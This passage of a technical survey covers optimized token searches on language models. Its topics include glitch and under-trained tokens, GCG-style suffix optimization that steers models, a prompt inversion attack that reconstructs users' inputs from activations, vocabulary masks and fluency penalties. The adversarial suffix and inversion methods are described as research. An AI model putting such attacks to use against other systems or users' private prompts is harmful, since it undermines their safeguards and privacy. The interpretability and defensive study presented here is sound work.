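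This may explain glitch tokens. The centroid is the average of all the tokens, so it always lies inside the hull, and in GPT-2 small the strange tokens are the ones nearest to it. One could test the idea by drawing random vectors *h* and recording which token scores highest for each. Any token that scores highest at least once is not inside the hull. But a token that never does may not be inside either, and in hundreds of dimensions the test is very likely to give misleading results.

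Suppose that GPT-2 small's ordinary tokens lie in random directions from the centroid, at their average distance of 3.39. For a strange token at distance 1.54 to outscore all of them, its score would have to be more than nine standard deviations above its average, which would never happen in a practical number of random draws of *h*. But if *h* has length 1 and points from the centroid toward the strange token, that token scores about 1.5 above the average, while the best ordinary token scores only about 0.5 above it. Only other strange tokens nearby would be likely to score close to it.

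In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) therefore search for an *h* that gives the tested token the highest score, instead of drawing one at random. They start with *h* equal to the token's own output embedding. If another token scores higher, they reflect *h* across the plane where the two tokens tie, so that the tested token scores higher than the other. They repeat this up to 2,500 times. For any tokens that remain, they use linear programming, which either finds such an *h* or proves that none exists.

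They tested seven language models, including GPT-2, and found that every token could score highest. Of the 143 translation models they tested, 13 had tokens that could never score highest, and all 13 came from the same group of 32 models. Most of these tokens were single characters or garbled text, and only two were word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and found no such tokens.

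The main reason is probably the number of dimensions. Grivas and colleagues estimate that with 10,000 tokens and random output embeddings, one would not expect any such tokens above about 30 dimensions. The models they tested have at least 256, so in practice the hull does not explain why GPT-2 fails to repeat its glitch tokens. For each token, some *h* would make the model choose it, but there may be no prompt that makes the network compute that vector. Grivas and colleagues also found that rare tokens generally took the most steps to check, and they suggest that a network may have trouble learning to produce vectors in the regions where such tokens score highest.

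### Whether the embeddings form a smooth surface

Researchers often assume that data such as embeddings lie near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If this were true of tokens, a search could in principle move along the surface from one meaningful embedding to the next. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the assumption on GPT-2, Pythia and two other models by counting how many tokens lie within a distance *r* of a given token. On a smooth surface with *D* dimensions, this number grows as

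$$N(r)\propto r^{D}$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope *D*. If the slope changes by more than chance would explain, the surface is not smooth around that token, or it curves sharply. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser structure that has more dimensions at short range than at long range, so the slope can fall as distance grows but cannot rise.

All four models had tokens where the test rejected a smooth surface, and three had tokens where it rejected the looser structure too. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the test found no irregularity and the slope was about 53. At that slope, a 23% increase in distance would raise the count from one token to the entire vocabulary, so the method has to detect changes of slope within a narrow range of distances.

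In GPT-2, the irregular tokens are those that can occur only at the beginning of a word. In Pythia, nearly all are word fragments or short strings with little meaning of their own. They are not simply the under-trained tokens. Two of the models have the same vocabulary but quite different irregular tokens, so training must affect which tokens are irregular. Robinson and colleagues predict that models will respond less consistently to prompts containing irregular tokens. They base this on a theorem about when irregularities in the embeddings carry over to the output. Because of these irregularities, a path between two tokens in a token search may not stay near meaningful embeddings.

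### How much a soft prompt gains

Akar measured how much the restriction to real tokens weakens an ActGCG suffix by replacing its twenty tokens with twenty free vectors and optimizing them for 150 steps towards the same target activations. The table shows how many of the 30 answers were in German for targets made with the steering vector at two strengths.

| Model | Strength | Free vectors | Real tokens |
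|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 96.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 70.0% | 96.7% |

At strength 1.0, free vectors did much better than real tokens on Gemma-2-2B. The gap of 13 prompts is too large to plausibly be chance, although the result for real tokens varies between runs and rose to 70% when Akar repeated the search with more precise model weights. Free vectors can make the model answer in German at this strength, so the lower result for real tokens comes from the tokens themselves or from the difficulty of searching among them.

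On Qwen3-1.7B at strength 2.0, the free vectors did worse than the real tokens by eight prompts, even though Akar reports that they reach lower losses than any suffix of real tokens. Many of the answers were empty. Akar thinks the steering vector was too strong and pushed the activations so far that the model could not produce text. If so, the real tokens did better because they matched a bad target less closely. Alternatively, the free vectors may do damage outside the positions where the loss measures the match, since the model can still attend to them while it writes the answer. Steering Qwen3-1.7B directly at strength 2.0, without a suffix, would help distinguish the two explanations. If those answers were also empty, the problem would be the target.

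### Rounding vectors to tokens

Akar also tried to turn the optimized vectors into text by replacing each one with the token whose embedding pointed in the most similar direction. None of the resulting suffixes produced a German answer. To a first approximation, the change in the activation is

$$\Delta a\approx\sum_{i=1}^{20}J_i\,\delta_i$$

where *δ*ᵢ is the rounding error at position *i* and *J*ᵢ describes how the activation responds to small changes there. The optimizer chose all twenty vectors to work together, and nothing ensures that the twenty errors cancel. The errors are also large. Typical tokens in GPT-J, for example, are about 1.4 apart, so a free vector can be far from all of them.

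Rounding works better when the target comes from real text. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou et al., 2025) reconstructed airline reviews from Llama-65B's activations after 60 layers. Optimizing free vectors and rounding them recovered 38.5% of the tokens. Unlike ActGCG's steered target, this target has an exact solution made of real embeddings, and its activation is known at every position.

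Even so, most tokens came out wrong. Many different inputs produce similar activations after so many layers, and Qu and colleagues found that the optimized vectors were often far from the true embeddings. They therefore added a penalty for straying from the vocabulary:

$$\min_{v}\;\lVert F(v)-A\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\min_{t}\lVert v_i-E_t\rVert^2$$

Here *F*(*v*) is the activation that the vectors produce, and *A* is the target. The second term is a penalty that adds up each vector's squared distance to its nearest token, and λ sets its strength. As λ increased, accuracy first rose and then fell, probably because a strong penalty holds the vectors near the wrong tokens from the start.

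They also replaced rounding with a direct test. At each position, from left to right, the procedure takes the ten tokens nearest to the optimized vector and ten more that a smaller language model predicts from the text recovered so far. It runs the large model on each and keeps the token whose activation at that position is closest to the target. Trying the entire vocabulary at each position, as the SipIt procedure does, would recover the text perfectly, but with 32,000 tokens it would take up to 1,600 times as many tests. The smaller model's suggestions help with punctuation and words like "of", which are easily confused in embedding space.

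| Optimization | Rounding to the nearest token | Testing tokens one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 38.5% | 65.1% |
| With penalty | 54.9% | 88.4% |

Each change helps on its own, and the one-by-one test helps more than the penalty. ActGCG can't use that test, because it has no target activation at the suffix positions.

A method that optimizes input vectors could use a penalty that keeps them close to actual tokens, not just somewhere among them. An older method that Qu and colleagues examined builds each input vector as a weighted average of all the embeddings, which keeps it inside their convex hull. It recovered only 0.4% of the tokens from the fourth layer of a smaller Llama model and none from the eighth. Qu and colleagues blame gradients that almost vanish when the method adjusts the weights, but the hull also includes large regions far from any ordinary token, such as the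 area around GPT-J's centroid. The penalty discourages vectors from settling far from every token, but it treats under-trained tokens like any others. In GPT-J, a vector at the centroid would incur almost no penalty, because " SolidGoldMagikarp" and similar tokens are only 0.06 away.

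## Excluding, discouraging or repairing strange tokens

Under-trained tokens belong to the vocabulary, so keeping a vector close to the vocabulary does not keep them out of a result. The simplest remedy is to forbid them. Researchers have also rewarded fluent text, had a second model rewrite the result, and changed which tokens a model receives for a troublesome piece of text.

### Vocabulary masks

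A vocabulary mask is a list of tokens that a search is not allowed to choose. In GCG, the program gives masked tokens the worst possible score before it builds the shortlists, so the next-best tokens take their places. Each step still tests as many candidates as before, and the mask adds almost no computation. The mask applies only to replacements, so a forbidden token in the starting sequence stays until the search replaces it.

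By default, Gray Swan AI's nanoGCG allows only ASCII tokens. ASCII is a standard set of 128 characters covering unaccented letters, digits, common punctuation and some control characters. The documentation lists no option to exclude special, unreachable or under-trained tokens, so researchers who want those masks have to add them. Each mask removes only some of the strange tokens.

| Mask | Removes, for example | Leaves, for example |
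|---|---|---|
| ASCII only | " Portály", Chinese words, partial UTF-8 tokens | " SolidGoldMagikarp", " Mediabestanden" |
| No special tokens | Markers for the start of a text or the end of a message | Ordinary tokens that spell out the same marker |
| No unreachable tokens | Gemma's spare byte token for "a" | " SolidGoldMagikarp", which survives the round trip |
| No detected under-trained tokens | " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J | Rare tokens that the detection method missed |

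The ASCII mask is a poor filter for under-trained tokens because many of them are usernames and code fragments written in ASCII. It also excludes most of the world's scripts. A search for a suffix that produces German answers could use "Antwort" but not "für" or "schön". If the target activation came from a Japanese text, the mask would exclude nearly every token in that text.

Masking confirmed under-trained tokens removes much less of the vocabulary, only 200 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-J. It would also stop under-trained tokens with near-identical embeddings from crowding the shortlist. However, each list is valid for only one model, and its length depends on how "under-trained" is defined. A mask based on the three-task test that Tang and colleagues used would remove about 12% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary, probably including many well-trained tokens.

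Another method is to restrict the optimizer to a list of permitted tokens. *Prompts have evil twins* encoded a collection of English text with the Llama tokenizer and permitted only the tokens that appeared in it, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens. Every token on such a list is reachable, because the tokenizer produced it, and few are under-trained, because they all occur in ordinary text.

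They then searched for replacements for 100 English prompts, starting from GPT-4's guess at each prompt, and measured how closely the model's answers to the replacement matched its answers to the original. The masked search did better on about 56% of the prompts, which is consistent with chance, and its results contained fewer special characters. So removing almost half the vocabulary did no measurable harm. But the prompts were in English and the mask kept the English tokens, so masking could do more harm with other targets, or in a search that has to match an activation.

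None of these masks guarantees that a sequence survives the round trip, because this depends on which tokens are next to each other. For example, every mask in the table permits the tokens "t" and "he", which are common, reachable and made of ASCII letters, but when they are adjacent, their decoded text is re-encoded as the single token "the".

A mask can guarantee that a sequence survives the round trip only if it excludes every pair of tokens that could fail. With a tokenizer like GPT-2's, the mask could permit only reachable tokens that consist of a space followed by letters. No merge could then cross from one token to the next, so the sequence would always survive, provided the text after it does not begin with a letter. But the search could not use punctuation, digits or word endings, and it could still choose an under-trained token such as " SolidGoldMagikarp".

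### Trading activation for fluency

A mask either permits a token or forbids it everywhere. A fluency objective instead lowers a sequence's score for each token that is improbable in its context. Thompson and colleagues developed a method of this kind, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), to find readable prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron or direction. It maximizes

$$L_\lambda(s)=f(s)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

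where *f*(*s*) is the activation, *n* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The weight λ determines how much fluency counts. The average of the logarithms, with its sign reversed, is the text's cross-entropy, which measures how surprising the text is to the model. For 12-token passages from the Pile, it averages 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat prompts below 6 as within the range of ordinary text.

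The penalty discourages under-trained tokens because models learn not to predict them. A token with a probability of one in 100 million has a log-probability of about −18.4, so in a 12-token prompt with λ = 1 it lowers the objective by about 1.2 more than an average token does. The search will still choose it if it raises the activation by more than that. The penalty also discourages most non-canonical pairs, since models usually give them low probability, but it does not rule them out.

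For a search that matches a target activation, *f* would be the negative squared distance. The weight λ would need a new value, because squared distances can be on a very different scale from a neuron's activation.

The best weight depends on the neuron and on how readable the prompt has to be, so EPO uses several weights at once. Thompson and colleagues chose eight between 0.1 and 10 and kept one prompt for each. At every step, EPO generates 32 candidates from each prompt. It does this as GCG does, from a shortlist of 512 tokens per position, but uses the gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency term. It then evaluates all 256 candidates and keeps the best one for each weight, whichever prompt it came from. Every 30 steps, it discards all but one prompt to escape local minima. With a single prompt and a weight of 0, EPO is the same as GCG.

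The result is a set of prompts along a trade-off curve, from fluent text with weak activation to garbled text with strong activation. These are four for a neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, with cross-entropies calculated from the published perplexities.

| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "STV is the best format on TV, the radio and" | 3.4 | 0.13 |
| "OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and" | 3.9 | 2.10 |
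| "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or" | 4.5 | 3.03 |
| "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA" | 9.0 | 3.62 |

Fluency reduces this neuron's activation only a little, since the third prompt reached 84% of the highest activation. For a neuron in layer 2, a prompt with a similar cross-entropy of 4.4 reached an activation of only 2.59, while the strongest prompt reached 6.71 with a cross-entropy of about 12.

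Another neuron, in layer 10, responds to phrases like "for example". At a cross-entropy of 4, EPO's prompts activated it 1 to 1.5 units more than the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. But the search was unreliable. Across 60 runs with different random starts, the highest activation at a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6.

In another experiment, closer to activation matching, Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions in each of seven layers and looked for inputs whose activations pointed as far as possible along them. When EPO could return any text, it beat the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile. When the researchers limited its prompts to a cross-entropy below 6, the Pile passages did slightly better. For these directions, EPO's advantage over scanning existing text therefore came from prompts less fluent than ordinary text.

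### Later tests of fluency

A search that changes one token at a time has particular trouble producing fluent text. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one usually produces nonsense, so the search may never reach a better word. *ContextBench* proposes two additions to EPO that change many tokens together. EPO-Assist gives the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 steps and asks for new variations. Every 15 steps, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation and a random quarter of the others, then replaces the rest using a model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text.

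The benchmark tested them on 205 features from sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into many components, only a few active at once. It compared only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO-Inpainting achieved a higher activation than plain EPO on 60% of the features and a lower one on 37%. For EPO-Assist, the figures were 57% and 38%. Plain EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of the features, but most of GCG's outputs fell outside this cross-entropy range, so the result mainly confirms that GCG rarely produces fluent text.

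Without the fluency condition, the order reverses and GCG does better than EPO. When Cardoso and colleagues compared activations alone, GCG won on 63.2% of 486 Gemma 2 2B features. They ran six independent GCG searches and kept the best result, while EPO's prompts tended to become minor variations of one another.

They also tested whether a fluency penalty helps GCG avoid local minima. It did not help on the 50 mostly difficult features they tested, where larger penalties lowered the activations. In *Prompts have evil twins*, the search with a penalty also gave a worse match than the search without one on 70% of the prompts, although its results contained fewer strange tokens.

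The penalty could still be worthwhile if it made the results easier to interpret, so Cardoso and colleagues had three people, one of them an author, rate prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches known examples). GCG's prompts scored about the same with a penalty of λ = 1 as without one. Prompts with higher activations were generally easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645. Nearly all the prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any dataset example were interpretable, even though nothing had made the search produce fluent text.

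The raters saw an explanation of each feature and examples from a dataset before they judged the prompts. The ratings therefore measure how well people recognize a pattern they already know, not whether they could discover it from the prompt. Fluent text might help more with discovery. ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues' method, scored significantly higher than GCG. It starts from text the model suggests and gradually increases the fluency penalty, but it also differs from GCG in several other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to fluency.

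Cross-entropy is also only a rough measure of fluency. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.94 in a small test for *ContextBench*, but it favours generic sentences and can give good scores to simple repetition. Its values also depend on the model used to compute it.

### Rewriting the suffix halfway

Akar tried a more abrupt intervention with ActGCG. The search optimized a single suffix on the summed losses for 20 training prompts, and Akar tested the finished suffix on 30 new ones. At step 125 of 250, a larger model rewrote the suffix as coherent text of the same length, and the search continued. For comparison, he also ran the full search first and had the model rewrite only the final suffix. The table shows how many of the new prompts Gemma-2-2B answered in German.

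| Rewriting model | Halfway | Only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% (no rewriting) | 73.3% (no rewriting) |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% | 0.0% |

When GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix halfway through the run, the final suffix produced German answers on 29 prompts, compared with 22 without the rewrite. The loss jumped after the rewrite, then fell again and ended at about the same level as without it, so the additional German answers probably do not come from a closer match to the target activations.

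Akar suggests that the interruption helps the search explore new suffixes. Another possibility is that GPT-5.5 recognized the theme of the garbled suffix and wrote something like an instruction, part of which survived the remaining 125 steps. Results on the larger Gemma-2-9B fit this second explanation, since words with a clear meaning should work on both models, unlike peculiarities of one model's embeddings. On Gemma-2-9B, the suffix without rewriting worked on only 5% of the 20 training prompts, whereas the rewritten ones worked on all 30 new prompts.

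In the searches for single prompts, however, starting from "Please answer in German" did not help. A shared suffix may benefit more from an instruction, because it can't adapt to each prompt. Starting a shared search from that sentence would test this. Another useful control would replace the suffix with unrelated text halfway through the search, to see whether the interruption alone helps.

The evidence for a general benefit is weak. Each percentage comes from one suffix, so the 30 test prompts do not show how much the result would vary between searches. On Llama-3.2-3B, rewriting raised success only from 96.7% to 100%. On the other behaviour in the thesis, rewriting halfway generally made the results worse.

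Rewriting halfway does not ensure a readable result either, because the search keeps swapping tokens without regard to fluency. These swaps can also bring back under-trained tokens or create token pairs that fail the round trip. For interpretation, rewriting at the end may be more useful. With GPT-5.5, it produced readable text that worked on 21 prompts, one fewer than the original suffix. Llama-3.1-8B failed completely at the same task, so the result depends heavily on the rewriting model, and the rewritten text needs its own test.

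### Repairing tokens without changing the model

GlitchPatch, by Tang and colleagues, splits the parts of a text that a model handles badly into different tokens, without changing the text or the model's weights. This can work because models can often understand text split into unusual tokens.

Tang and colleagues tried deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens, so that the tokenizer stops one step earlier, but this caused more failures than it fixed in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.8-27B. It repaired 36.82% and 40.73% of the glitch tokens, respectively, but made 9.73% and 6.48% of the normal tokens, which are far more numerous, fail. For example, without the rule for the glitch token "rastructure", Qwen3.8-27B's tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model no longer handles the word correctly.

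GlitchPatch therefore does not change the merge rules. The tokenizer encodes the text as usual, and a program then looks up each token in a table and replaces known glitch tokens with other tokens for the same bytes. "Infrastructure" stays intact because the replacement happens after the merges are complete.

To build the table, the program finds the ways of covering each glitch token's bytes with normal tokens, including ones that played no part in its merge history. It ranks these sequences by how often their tokens and adjacent pairs fail simple tests, then tries the best eight in complete prompts. A replacement first has to pass one check each for repeating, spelling and measuring the text. It then receives a score based on twelve further prompts, which with the default settings is

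$$U=\frac{N_{\text{fixed}}}{12}-2\,\frac{N_{\text{broken}}}{N_{\text{passed}}}-0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

Here *N*_passed is the number of prompts the model handled correctly with the original token, *N*_fixed and *N*_broken are the numbers of prompts that the replacement fixes and breaks, and Δ is the number of extra tokens, at most eight. Suppose the original token passes four of the twelve prompts. A replacement that fixes seven of the other eight, breaks none and adds two tokens scores 0.58. If it also breaks one of the four, the score drops to 0.08, just above the required minimum of 0.05. The highest-scoring replacement enters the table only if it also passes four final tests.

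Across ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal tokens began to fail, because GlitchPatch never replaces them. The best competing method, which trains a small addition to the model, repaired 70.73%. Tang and colleagues also tested always splitting a glitch token into the two pieces it was merged from. This repaired only 38% to 44% on three models, so choosing each token's replacement individually makes a large difference.

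The repair also helped with practical tasks that had glitch tokens in the input. Average accuracy across five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8% on questions about names, exact copying and code completion.

The high repair rate partly reflects the broad definition of a glitch token, because a model can more easily spell a word or count its letters when the word is split into smaller pieces. But the average repair rate was still 82.2% for tokens that failed the repetition task, so the definition does not explain most of the result. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of glitch tokens had no possible replacement, mostly because they were already very short. The published procedure also keeps the original token if it fails all twelve scoring prompts, since *N*_passed is then 0. This could leave some of the most severely under-trained tokens unrepaired.

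Tang and colleagues did not test the method on sequences found by a token search. If a model used the method, the search would have to treat the replacement table as part of the tokenizer, because the model would never receive a listed glitch token from typed text. A suffix containing one would reach the model as different tokens, and each replacement would shift later tokens by up to eight positions. The new sequence is usually non-canonical for the original tokenizer, so an ordinary round-trip test would reject the tokens that the model receives.

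### The argument over exclusion

*ContextBench* argues for fluent inputs because they are more likely to occur in use and reveal patterns that generalize. Searching for the strongest activation can mislead even without strange tokens. Thompson and colleagues warn that the prompts that activate a neuron most may not represent its usual function. At activations above 5, their "example" neuron responds mainly to example-related phrases, but many other kinds of prompts activate it more weakly. Under-trained tokens add to the problem because training hardly shaped the model's response to them.

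Excluding ordinary tokens can also make a result more informative. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that make the model output "dog", they rejected any prompt containing that word, because the search otherwise often just repeated it. The search then found other prompts, including one that begins with "animaux", French for "animals".

One argument against excluding strange tokens is that they also occur in normal use. Tang and colleagues give the example of the glitch token "fortawesome". The model correctly described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", with a space, but without the space it described a game about building forts. Any user might trigger this failure, but a search that excluded the token could not find it.

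Unexpected solutions can also reveal how a model works. In one *ContextBench* task, the search had to change a sentence in a story about a healthcare plan so that the model would call the plan "rash". It produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which made the word more likely through its medical meaning. The result is weak evidence of how people write, but it shows that the model's prediction responds to both meanings of the word.

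Studies disagree on whether the odd tokens in searched prompts matter. *Prompts have evil twins* replaced each of the first six tokens of a prompt, one at a time, with a placeholder for unknown text. This generally changed the model's output more for searched prompts than for natural ones, which suggests that the odd tokens affect the output. The later study by Melamed and colleagues found that many tokens had little influence. It removed tokens instead of replacing them, which may explain part of the difference.

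These disagreements concern two kinds of restriction, fluency penalties and masks on under-trained tokens. Fluency penalties lower the activation in most tests, and the one study with human ratings found no gain in interpretability from a penalty alone. Those results don't count against masking under-trained tokens, since gibberish can consist entirely of well-trained tokens. A mask of confirmed under-trained tokens removes at most 2% of the vocabulary, so it is a reasonable default when the aim is to explain how a model responds to ordinary text.

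Running the same search without the mask would still be useful. If the unrestricted search gets much closer to the target and its result contains under-trained tokens, researchers could replace each of them with normal tokens that spell the same text, as GlitchPatch does. If the activation stays close to the target, the text matters more than which tokens spell it. If the match disappears, it probably depended on the under-trained embeddings, although re-tokenizing can also disturb an activation for other reasons. To see how large that disturbance normally is, researchers could replace well-trained tokens in the same suffix the same way.
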